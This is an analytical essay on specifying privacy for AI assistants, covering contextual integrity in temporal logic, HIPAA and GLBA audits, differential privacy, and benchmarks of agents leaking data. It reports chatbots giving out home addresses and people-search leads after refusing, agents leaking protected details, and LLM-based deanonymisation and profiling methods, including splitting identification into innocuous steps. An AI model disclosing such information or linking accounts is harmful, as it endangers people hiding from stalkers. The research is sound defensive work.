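Only one of the man's three requests, the weekly letter, is about contact. The other two are for information about where the woman lives and when she is at home. Computer scientists have been writing rules about personal information in temporal logic since at least 2006, and much of that work starts from a philosophical theory of privacy.

### Contextual integrity

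A woman's postman, dentist and neighbours all know her new address, and she doesn't mind, but she would mind if her former boyfriend learned it. Privacy therefore can't mean secrecy, because she would have lost it when the postman found out.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, such as healthcare, friendship or work. Each norm has five parameters, and changing any one can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

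| Parameter | A medical flow | A flow of an address |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | A patient | The woman who moved |
| Sender | The patient | The woman's sister |
| Recipient | Her doctor | The former boyfriend |
| Information type | Her symptoms | A home address |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which the information travels) | The doctor will keep it confidential | The woman told her sister in confidence |

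The medical flow respects the norms of healthcare, but it would break them if the recipient were the patient's employer. The sister breaks a confidence by giving the address to the former boyfriend, but she could give it to an ambulance crew. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, lists other transmission principles, including consent, notice to the subject, and reciprocity, as when friends confide in each other.

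Nissenbaum (2007) offers the theory as a way to evaluate flows of information and doesn't claim that it fully defines privacy. The theory appeals to engineers because a program can store all five parameters but can't do much with the instruction to respect someone's privacy.

### From norms to formulas

Nissenbaum and three computer scientists put part of her theory of contextual integrity into temporal logic. In their model, as Kafura (2009) outlines it in *Contextual Integrity*, each step of a trace records what every agent knows, which roles the agents hold, and who sends what to whom. Sending a message adds its contents to what the recipient knows. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) divides norms into positive ones, which allow flows of information, and negative ones, which forbid them.

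The US health privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, have both kinds. Let p₁ send p₂ a message, for purpose u, that contains information t about a person q. One positive norm says that a hospital may disclose health information for treatment:

P: Hospital(p₁) and CareProvider(p₂, q) and HealthInfo(t) and Treatment(u).

One negative norm says that psychotherapy notes need the patient's authorisation:

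N: if PsychotherapyNotes(t), then ONCE Authorises(q, p₁, p₂, t).

A law contains many norms of each kind. A transmission is lawful if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

MaySend = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …).

The safety specification is then that, at every event in the trace, if Send(p₁, p₂, m), then MaySend(p₁, p₂, m).

If a hospital sends a patient's psychotherapy notes to her surgeon without her authorisation, P holds but N fails, so the transmission is unlawful. Breaking one prohibition makes a transmission unlawful, however many permissions apply. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment without authorisation, so an engineer adds this condition to N with "or". For an exception to a positive norm, the engineer adds the condition with "and". For example, a hospital may report domestic violence, but only if it tells the victim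 about the report.

### Two complete laws in logic

Small examples like these don't show that the method can handle a real statute. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, therefore formalised every requirement about transmitting information in the main disclosure sections of HIPAA and of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers banks and other financial institutions. The result runs to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. The "LFP" in the name of their logic, PrivacyLFP, stands for "least fixed point", a device for definitions that refer to themselves. They needed it because a clause in GLBA makes some disclosures lawful only if another disclosure would have been lawful.

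The two laws have opposite defaults. HIPAA has 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions, and it forbids whatever no positive norm permits. GLBA has no positive norms, 5 negative norms and 10 exceptions, so it permits whatever it doesn't forbid. An engineer writing norms for a personal AI must make the same choice. With GLBA's default, the assistant gives out an address unless a rule stops it, so a stalker needs to find only one case that the rules don't cover. If the engineer chooses HIPAA's default, the assistant gives out an address only for listed reasons and refuses anyone whose reason isn't listed.

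Formalising GLBA also exposed a loophole. Suppose a bank lawfully gives a customer's details to company A. Under one clause, company A may pass them to company B only if the bank could lawfully have given them to B directly. But the clause covers only companies that receive information *from a bank*. Company B received it from A, so the clause doesn't restrict what B does next. DeYoung and colleagues wrote a corrected formula that traces the information back to the bank through any number of companies. An address can also be passed on repeatedly, so a rule for a personal AI should cover later recipients as well as the first.

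HIPAA doesn't make clear whether someone who receives information from a hospital for one purpose may later use it for another. Most people would say that a florist who receives an address to deliver flowers may not keep it for other uses. But strictly limiting use to the stated purposes can backfire. In an example from DeYoung and colleagues, a doctor sends blood to a laboratory and forgets to list billing as a purpose, so the laboratory can't bill the patient and doesn't do the analysis.

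The logic could express the structure of both laws, including deadlines and opt-outs, but it couldn't define when some of the basic predicates are true. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital give the police information about a patient who has died if the hospital suspects a crime. The formula includes a predicate for this suspicion, and without it the clause would let the hospital give the police any dead patient's records. But no formula defines what counts as suspecting a crime. The predicate is subjective, and so is the purpose of a disclosure in most cases. DeYoung and colleagues found that virtually every HIPAA clause depends on a purpose or a belief. Nearly every clause in both laws also depends on what a message contains, which is hard for a program to determine when the message is in ordinary English.

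### An audit that leaves questions for people

A hospital must follow a law even when parts of it need judgement. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) present an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest for people to decide. It uses three truth values: true, false and unknown. A subjective predicate is unknown until a person supplies an answer.

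Take the policy that a hospital may send someone a patient's health information only if

(DoctorOf(p₂, q) and Treatment(u)) or ONCE Consents(q, p₁, p₂, t).

Suppose the log is complete about who is whose doctor and who has consented, and it contains three messages about a patient named Alice.

| Message | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her list of medications, to Dr Bell, for a "sleep study" | Bell is her doctor; she has not consented | Unknown: is a sleep study treatment? |
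| Her test results, to her insurer | She consented last week | Lawful |
| Her medical history, to her employer | The employer is not her doctor; she has not consented | Violation |

For the first message, the algorithm replaces each known predicate with its value. The condition becomes "(true and Treatment(sleep study)) or false", which simplifies to Treatment(sleep study). This is the *residual policy*, the part that remains after the algorithm has used everything in the log. A compliance officer then has one question to answer about that message and none about the other two.

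If the hospital stores consents in a separate system, the third message is also undecided, and its residual is whether Alice consented. The hospital can add the consent records later and run the algorithm again on the residual alone. This is safe because Garg and colleagues prove that any fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual. They also prove that the residual contains only predicates the log leaves unknown, and that the algorithm always finishes. A rule about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages, so to guarantee that the algorithm finishes, they require every such rule to begin with a condition that only finitely many items in the log can meet, such as being a message that someone sent.

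They estimate that the algorithm can settle every predicate automatically in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses about transmission, or 20 per cent, and at least 80 per cent of the predicates in another 24. In the other 43 clauses, about half, people must settle more than 20 per cent of the predicates. DeYoung and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that organisations could enforce 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 12 of the 15 in GLBA with little or no audit effort per transmission. The two estimates measure different things, since a clause can contain a subjective predicate and still need little work each time someone sends a message.

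Even the lower figure may be too high for a personal AI. In Garg and colleagues' introductory example, senders label each message with its purpose and the kind of information it contains. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the content labels may be wrong. A hospital clerk has little reason to mislabel a message and can lose her job for doing it. With a personal AI, the user states the purpose, so a man who wants to find his former girlfriend can type "school reunion".

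Timing is a bigger problem, because the algorithm is for audits after the event. It can also work as a runtime monitor, but only if the policy has no subjective predicates and no duties to do something later. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that a hospital's computers treat unknown predicates as true and that auditors check them afterwards. This makes sense in a hospital, where a doctor may need a record within minutes and the hospital can discipline people who abuse the system. But an audit can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stalker, so an assistant asked for an address should probably treat unknown predicates as false and refuse, even though this turns away some victims too.

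Somebody also has to audit the subjective conditions. Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm, which learns from past audits how often to check them on a limited budget. A hospital already employs people who are allowed to read its records, but an AI company's staff would have to read users' private requests to do this auditing.

### How well AI agents keep to the norms

Most developers of AI agents don't use formulas like these. They rely on the model to recognise which flows are appropriate, and researchers have built benchmarks to test whether it does.

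Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) present AgentCIScope, which gives agents office tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send the hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent needs some of the candidate's file to write the update, but the file also contains a sensitive background check that the manager shouldn't receive. For each task, a language model listed the information that the agent must not pass on. An item stayed on the list only if the model judged its disclosure wrong in each of three roles, as a person who is strict about privacy, a pragmatic person and an unconcerned one.

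The researchers ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, leaking at least one protected item in 32.5 per cent of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software did worst, at 94.4 per cent. All 12 completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, so the leaks don't come from general incompetence. The agent software also made a difference, since Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. Over five attempts at each task, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46 per cent of tasks, which matters for an assistant that does the same job every week.

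These rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only those on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The comparison between kinds of information is more useful. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the protected credit-card details and 29.4 per cent of the social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of the booking details. A hotel booking can be more dangerous than a card number to someone hiding from a stalker, because the stalker can learn from it where she will be and when.

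Training can reduce leaks. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-4 write about 700 examples, each with a task, some facts the task requires and some facts it would be wrong to share. They trained small models to reason about which was which, with the reward

R = (share of required facts included) − (share of restricted facts included).

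An answer that includes all the required facts and one of two restricted ones scores 1 − ½ = ½. Sharing everything and sharing nothing both score 0. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model included every required fact and no restricted one in 73.4 per cent of test tasks, up from 24.5 per cent. A Qwen model twice that size improved from 37.5 to 50 per cent. The test set had only 73 examples, but the training also cut leaks by up to 40 per cent on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human annotations.

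The reward has two weaknesses. It matches keywords, so a model could avoid the penalty by paraphrasing a restricted fact. And GPT-4 determined which facts were restricted, so the models learned the norms as GPT-4 applied them.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model should decide who may see a document at all. The researchers built a gate that sits between an assistant and a clinic's documents and follows a written policy. When people labelled how sensitive each document was and which roles could see it, the gate made the right decision for all 2,520 combinations of 24 requesters and 105 documents. The researchers then had seven configurations of language models write the labels instead. The models identified a document's sensitivity correctly in 78 to 86 per cent of cases, but their lists of permitted roles matched the clinic's policy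 in only 23 to 80 per cent. When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs.

The lists came from one small group of researchers. Another clinic might well write different ones, which supports Thornton and colleagues' explanation that a document's contents don't determine who ought to read it. Even a better model couldn't tell from a blood test alone who the clinic had decided should see it. The models also made errors on cases that courts had already decided. The most accurate one matched the courts' decisions on 87.8 per cent of 214 information flows from HIPAA cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

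### Leaking data and gathering it

The job candidate in AgentCIScope is a third party, so the benchmark covers the privacy of people other than the user, but only against disclosure to outsiders. The agent already has access to the candidate's background check, and the test is whether the agent passes the check on to someone other than its user. Most related benchmarks also test what an agent reveals. CIMemories (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests privacy in assistants with long-term memory.

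When a man asks his assistant to find a woman's address, the information flows the other way, from elsewhere to the user. An agent could score perfectly on AgentCIScope and still find the address and tell him, because he isn't an outsider. A low leakage rate therefore mainly benefits users and the people whose data they already hold, and is little evidence that someone a user is looking for is safe.

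The theory itself isn't limited in this way. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that norms should constrain what websites collect as well as what they share. The logic can also express a norm about gathering. With the user as recipient p₂, an engineer could write

if HomeAddress(t), then ONCE Shares(q, p₂, t),

which lets the assistant look up only addresses that their owners have given to the user. This would protect the woman who moved away, and a device could often check it from the user's contacts and messages. It would also block people with good reasons to look, and a positive norm that admitted them would depend on the user's word.

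### Whose norms, and for how long

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that any fixed list of norms misses the point of contextual integrity, drawing on earlier criticism by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu. Engineers take norms from statutes, surveys or their own judgement and then leave them unchanged, while the norms of real communities keep changing. For decades, telephone companies printed most customers' names and addresses in a book delivered to every house in town. A specification from that time would have let an assistant read out any listed address. The SoS-VO project page *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* describes work on formal models of how norms drift, but engineers using such a model would still have to decide which changes to accept.

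The critics' other objection is that norms need justification, because a common norm can still be wrong. In some families, a husband expects to know where his wife is at all times. A specification based on a survey of those families would treat this as the norm and let his assistant track her. Contextual integrity is supposed to catch such cases by testing whether a norm serves the people in the setting and the setting's purpose. The logic omits this step. Slides by the research group PrivaCI, *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, describe the formal work as covering the "descriptive component" of the theory. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, find a similar omission among researchers who study how people use technology, who often identify appropriate flows but rarely use the full theory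 to evaluate them.

Lan and colleagues accept that norms are subjective and changeable, but argue that even partial adherence can make agents more trustworthy. Partial enforcement has been useful in industry, without anyone first having to settle what privacy is. According to *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016), Microsoft used a formal language for the privacy policies of its search engine, Bing, and a tool that checked millions of lines of code against them.

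Ganesh and colleagues answer that imperfect protection can be worse than none if a false sense of security leads people to reveal more than they otherwise would. That worry is reasonable for the users they are writing about, who type private things into chatbots. It applies much less to a woman whose former boyfriend is using an assistant to look for her. She doesn't decide what to reveal based on his assistant's rules, and may not know he has one, so a rule that stops some of his searches leaves her better off.

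In her case, partial enforcement could mislead regulators and the company itself, who might take a proof about the listed norms as proof that the assistant respects privacy. Residual policies offer some protection against this mistake because they identify the conditions that nobody has checked yet. A company that published its unresolved predicates, such as Treatment(u) for a hospital or the user's purpose for a personal AI, would at least have to say who decides them.

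## How harmless facts combine to expose a person

A norm like those in HIPAA applies to each transmission separately. Suppose the woman who moved away is a 34-year-old nurse who likes swimming in lakes. A colleague might mention her town, job, age or hobby to a stranger without hesitation, and an assistant checking each fact separately would probably allow all four, but together they may fit only one or two people.

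Better norms for single facts don't prevent this kind of exposure. Let Allowed(t) be any predicate that approves or rejects a fact t without regard to what else the user has learned. If each of the four facts passes, a user can collect all four. To stop the combination, an engineer has to reject at least one of them for every user in every conversation, and none is an obvious choice. For example, an assistant that never revealed which town anyone works in would struggle to help a user book a local plumber.

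Many privacy filters look for direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, collected 166 chatbot queries in which people reveal things about themselves, and a standard detector found no identifiers in some of them. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that almost any information can help identify someone, so sorting facts into identifying and harmless ones is questionable. ITIF's *33 bits nonsense* (2011) quotes him to criticise privacy advocates' conclusions, but accepts the underlying mathematics.

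### Thirty-three bits

One bit of information halves the number of people a description could fit. Halving 8 billion people 33 times leaves about one, so singling out one person in the world takes about 33 bits. A fact that is true of a share P of people supplies −log₂ P bits. A fact true of half of them supplies 1 bit, and a fact true of one person in 1,024 supplies 10.

Suppose the nurse's town has 80,000 inhabitants. The shares in this table are invented, but realistic enough to show the arithmetic.

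| Fact | Share of everyone | Bits | People left | Share of those who match the facts above | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 80,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 800 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 800 |
| Is 34 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 10 | 1 in 40 | 5.3 | 20 |
| Swims in lakes | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 2 |
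| Total | | 35.2 | | | 31.9 | |

The left columns treat the facts as independent and total more than 33 bits, which suggests that nobody else matches. But nurses are all of working age, so a nurse is more likely than a random person to be 34, and if the hospital has a swimming club, its nurses are more likely to swim. The right columns account for this, and two people remain.

EFF's introduction to the subject gives a clearer example. Learning that someone is a Capricorn normally gives you 3.58 bits of information about who she is. It gives you only 1.63 bits if you already know she was born in December, and none if you know her birthday.

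On average, correlated facts narrow the search for a person less than they would if they were independent, but an unusual combination can narrow it more. Hardly any working nurses are 78, so knowing that someone is a nurse and is 78 narrows the search further than the share of people who are nurses and the share who are 78 would suggest. People with unusual lives are therefore easier to find than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

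Averages can also mislead about how identifiable a particular person is. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* counts 13.8 bits for an American ZIP code, 14.9 for a date of birth and 1 for sex. The total of 29.7 exceeds the 28 to 29 bits needed to identify one person in the US population. Yet the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found from census data that these three facts identified only 87 per cent of Americans. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis* describes a hundred people divided into a group of 99 and a group of one. Revealing someone's group gives away 0.08 bits on average, but 6.64 bits about the person who is alone, which identifies her completely. An AI company that reported only the average would hide the fact that its assistant exposes some people.

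Even a limit of 33 bits, about enough information to single out one person among everyone alive, is too high when the searcher knows the target. For example, a former boyfriend who has narrowed his search to two nurses will recognise the one he dated.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Statisticians have a rigorous way to handle combinations of harmless-looking releases. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its nurses have asked for an escort to the car park. The true number is 12, including the woman from the example, so anyone who knows that 11 other nurses asked could work out that she did too. To prevent this, the hospital adds a small random number to the count before publishing it.

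*Differential privacy* specifies how much randomness is enough. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, no published result is more than about 1.105 times as likely with her record as without it. She therefore loses very little privacy by being in the database. The total loss from successive releases is at most the sum of their ε values, so a hospital can set a limit on that sum and stop publishing when it reaches the limit.

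Differential privacy can protect a woman's record when someone publishes a statistic, but a man trying to find her wants the record itself. Suppose her town has 500 streets and he asks his assistant which one she lives on. Without her record, the assistant could only guess, and would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 lets her record raise that chance to at most about 0.22 per cent, so the answer would be useless to him, but also to an ambulance crew trying to reach her. Practitioners now often choose ε between 1 and 8, according to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024). At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow the assistant to name her street correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

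Benthall and Cummings point out that the definition of differential privacy deliberately ignores social norms and offers no guidance on choosing ε. They propose adding technical properties, such as the amount of noise, to the norms of contextual integrity. That could help the hospital decide how to publish its figure. But no amount of noise is suitable for an address, because the person asking either should have it or shouldn't.

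### Why no useful release is completely safe

Differential privacy provides a relative guarantee because a stronger one is impossible. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful database can meet this standard in general.

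Suppose the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret, and someone knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database then publishes average heights by nationality, that person can work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

The proof generalises this. Readers of a useful release learn something they couldn't have guessed. Suppose they can use it to compute an unpredictable string of bits r, and let y be a secret about somebody, also written in bits. An adversary receives the string y ⊕ r as outside knowledge. This is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1. He learns nothing from this string alone, because it looks random. Once he has the release, he can compute r, flip the bits back and read y. Much of the proof deals with extracting a suitable r when the release is noisy or only partly unpredictable.

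Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is arguably contrived, since somebody has to give him exactly the right string. Their theorem rules out a specification under which no answer may ever help anyone learn a private fact, unless the assistant gives no useful answers. It doesn't show that most releases are dangerous. But a woman's former boyfriend already has outside knowledge. He knows her job, her habits and her friends, so an answer that reveals nothing about her to anyone else may let him work out where she is.

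### What language models can work out

For a long time, most people were safe from this kind of search because connecting scattered facts took skill and many hours. Language models now let people do it quickly and with little skill.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 85.5 per cent right on its first guess. In one comment, written for the paper in the style of the real ones, the writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

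Staab and colleagues then used a commercial anonymiser to remove every place name and other direct reference it could find. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86 to 55 per cent. In simulated conversations where GPT-4 played both sides, a chatbot that asked innocent-looking questions inferred age, sex and location with 59.2 per cent accuracy. This matters if a personal AI can write to the target as well as read about her. The main limitation is that the researchers labelled the Reddit users by reading their posts, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers, not with verified facts.

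Knowing someone's age and city is usually not enough to identify her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised their posts and removed names and links before the agent tried to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Wrong answers can also cause harm, because a stalker who believes one could go to a stranger's home.

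A second experiment ran in the opposite direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. This is closer to the position of a man who knows a woman's name and wants to read what she writes under a pseudonym. The system first searched for likely candidates, then checked the best one and either accepted it or gave no answer. When the researchers made it cautious enough that 99 per cent of its proposed matches were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. The search alone found 4.4 per cent, and a method from before language models found 0.1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model's ability to check whether two descriptions fit the same person.

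The third experiment by Lermen and colleagues shows how harmless facts can combine to link a person's accounts. They took Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community and tried to match their accounts using only their opinions of films, which few people would consider private. With the system set so that 90 per cent of its matches were right, it matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

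These rates probably overstate the danger to people who try to stay anonymous. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who publicly link two accounts may not have cared much about anonymity, and their posts may still contain more clues after cleaning. Every LinkedIn profile in the second experiment also had a match to find. In a more realistic test, on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33, though the researchers had to judge by hand whether the matches were right. The scientists had also described their own research, which is more distinctive than most conversation. Larger crowds, however, gave only modest protection. When the system was set so that 90 per cent of its matches were right, its success rate fell from 68.3 per cent among 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent among 89,000.

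Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with minimal details, typically a name and an affiliation, and assembles a profile of the person from public sources. They report over 90 per cent factual accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than three dollars. Such an agent infers some details by combining several sources. No single source contains those details, so no publisher could have withheld them by checking its own page.

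### A budget for each person

If single facts are the wrong unit, an assistant could keep a running total for each person instead, and stop when the total gets too high. Let Told(p) be the set of facts about a person p that the assistant has given this user, and let k(F) be the number of people in the world who match a set of facts F. The specification would be that, at every event in the trace,

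for every person p: k(Told(p)) ≥ 20.

In the example of the nurse, the assistant could reveal her town, job and age, which together match 20 people, but not her hobby as well, which would narrow the group to two. A runtime monitor could enforce this as easily as a limit on letters, provided it could compute k, the number of people who match the revealed facts.

Some prototypes avoid computing k by giving each kind of fact a fixed weight. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a system that lets a cloud-based AI plan tasks without seeing all of a user's private data. Each field has a weight, and the system blocks any disclosure that would push an object's total above its threshold. According to the paper, this rule isn't a full information-theoretic guarantee, unlike a differential privacy budget.

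Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, refines this for conversations by making the weights grow when several kinds of fact appear together:

score = sum over kinds v of w(v) · (1 + α · deg(v)),

where w(v) is the weight of a kind of fact, deg(v) is the number of other kinds already disclosed, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When the score reaches a threshold, CAMP replaces the real details with invented ones before they reach the remote model. Panjwani tested thresholds from 1.5 to 2.5 on four invented conversations.

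CAMP is designed to protect users from a remote model, so applying it to a third party is a little unfair. Its list gives a location a weight of 0.5 but has no entry for a job, a hobby or an age, though it does cover dates of birth. The nurse's four facts therefore score 0.5, far below any of the thresholds. London and a village of 90 people would also get the same weight, although the village supplies about 17 more bits of identifying information.

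*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents BRANCH, a method for estimating k, the number of people who match all the facts in a text. A language model works out which facts depend on one another, estimates the share of people each fact fits given the facts it depends on, and multiplies the shares. Autism, for example, makes social anxiety much more likely, so multiplying the overall shares of people with each would underestimate how many have both. On Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, the best version of BRANCH came within a factor of five of the researchers' own figure about 73 per cent of the time.

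That is impressive for such a hard task, but it is weak support for a threshold. An estimate of 50 that is accurate to within a factor of five could mean anything from 10 people to 250, and more than a quarter of the estimates were further off than that. The researchers had also marked the relevant facts in each text for the model beforehand.

Li and colleagues used a cheaper version of BRANCH to rewrite users' queries. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated its estimates against real population statistics, and that it often makes k too low because it treats facts as independent. They defend this as an error on the safe side, but for unusual combinations, such as the 78-year-old nurse, the same assumption makes k too high. When the estimator lacks information, it defaults to a population of 400 million English speakers, so its highest estimates of anonymity may be based on the least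 information.

### Where the budget fails

Even if an engineer could compute k perfectly, the budget would still depend on a complete list of what the user has learned, and the user can always infer more from what he already knows. Nobody listing identifying facts would think of hook turns. The assistant may also pass on a paragraph or a photograph instead of a list of facts, and what those reveal depends on who examines them. A user can also save everything the assistant tells him today and give it to a better model next year. A proof that the assistant kept within the budget would cover only the inferences in its world model, just as the laptop's proof covered only the radios its engineer had listed.

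The man can also combine facts outside the system. He already knows that she is a nurse, that she is 34 and that she swims. If his assistant tells him only the name of her town, its ledger records one fact that fits 80,000 people, which is well within the limit. Combined with what he knows, that fact narrows the candidates to two. He could also learn half of what he needs from each of two assistants without either exceeding its limit. To be safe, an assistant would have to count everything he might already know, and then a single harmless fact could exceed the limit. This is the problem Dwork and Naor demonstrated with a contrived adversary, and a former boyfriend can cause it too.

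A budget also has to protect a particular secret. If a user asks about a woman by name, he already knows who she is, so it doesn't matter how many people match the description. The assistant should instead count the places where she might live, and perhaps the hours when she might be at home. Each count needs its own estimates and threshold.

The ledger can also list one person under two headings, such as a woman's real name and her pseudonymous account, if nobody has connected them yet. Even if each heading holds only a few harmless facts, the assistant exposes her by saying that both refer to the same person.

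It is less clear how much a longer memory would help. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks in systems of several AI agents, found that 62.2 per cent of first disclosures across all monitored channels came in the first three turns, with no evidence of a steady build-up later. A budget that lasts for one conversation might therefore catch many ordinary leaks. But the study counts protected values that agents disclosed, not conclusions that a reader could draw from several harmless facts, and a stalker can spread his questions over months. To track him for that long, the AI company would have to keep a file on every person its users ask about, and those files would be a target for theft.

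A simpler rule would forbid an assistant to say who is behind a pseudonymous account, no matter how few facts it uses. This rule requires no estimate of k and would protect many people from casual curiosity. But the assistant would also have to refuse a woman who wants to know which of her acquaintances is sending her anonymous threats. Lermen and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can reliably detect attempts to identify account holders, because a user can split the work into summarising, searching and ranking, all of which assistants do for innocent users every day.

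## Limiting access to people-search data and contact channels

In December 2025 the online magazine Futurism tested how readily xAI's chatbot Grok gives out home addresses. Its reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, sometimes adding only the word "address". Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok returned a current home address for ten people, an outdated one for seven and a correct workplace for four. In about a dozen cases it gave someone else's details, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright once. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses without being asked.

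ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests and cited privacy. xAI's terms of service prohibit violating a person's privacy, but Grok's model card, which describes what its filters should reject, didn't mention stalking or requests for personal information.

Two later checks had more mixed results. For *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI in January 2026 for "someone's home address", and all four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look. Gemini named four people-search sites and suggested property tax records, voter rolls and court filings. ChatGPT described the same kinds of sources, and named ten companies when he asked for them. For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked several chatbots in May for his own phone number. Grok refused, even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and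 death, but ChatGPT gave him an old number and then an old address.

Neither check repeats Futurism's test, since Sherman didn't name anyone and Novak is a single journalist, so they don't show whether Grok has improved in general. ChatGPT declined Futurism's requests but answered Novak's a few months later, so a refusal in one test is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond to the next request.

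### Restricting the means

Instead of "never help a stalker", which depends on the user's hidden purpose, an engineer could specify that the assistant never returns a private person's home address without an approved ground, such as her own permission or a court document that the user has to deliver to her. At every event in the trace,

if Return(u, q, a) and HomeAddress(q, a) and Private(q), then ONCE Ground(u, q),

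where u is the user, q is the person he asks about and a is the address.

Ground can be a fact about records, and a device can log Return. The other two predicates are harder. Software can recognise an address, but it needs reliable data to know whose home it is, and Grok got the person wrong for about a dozen of Futurism's names. Private requires distinguishing a nurse from a senator, and somebody has to decide how to classify a school governor or a man with a popular video channel. An engineer can avoid that decision by dropping Private and protecting everyone's home address. This does little harm, because people who want to write to a senator can use her office address.

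An answer can comply with the rule and still help a stalker find someone. Gemini's second answer to Sherman complies, because a list of people-search sites doesn't contain anyone's address. Naming the hospital where a nurse works also complies, although a stalker can wait for her outside. An engineer can add rules about workplaces and directions to data brokers, but a proof of compliance will cover only the kinds of help that somebody thought to list.

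### What permissions can guarantee

An AI company can tell its model not to help with such searches, but a similar instruction had almost no effect in one test. Chen and colleagues, who built the cheap profiling agent, instructed four models from 2024 and 2025 to refuse privacy-related tasks, then measured how often each model refused at four stages of the work. The only refusals came from GPT-4o, which refused 6.9 per cent of the time at one stage. Each stage looks like routine data processing, such as extracting facts from a page, so the models didn't treat it as profiling. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents collect information their task doesn't need, found that a privacy instruction left more than half of the risk in place and that marking information as confidential made leaks worse.

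Software that controls an agent's permissions doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy before the tool runs. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on the details of the call. For example, a rule can allow the agent to send a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. The program blocks any call that no rule allows.

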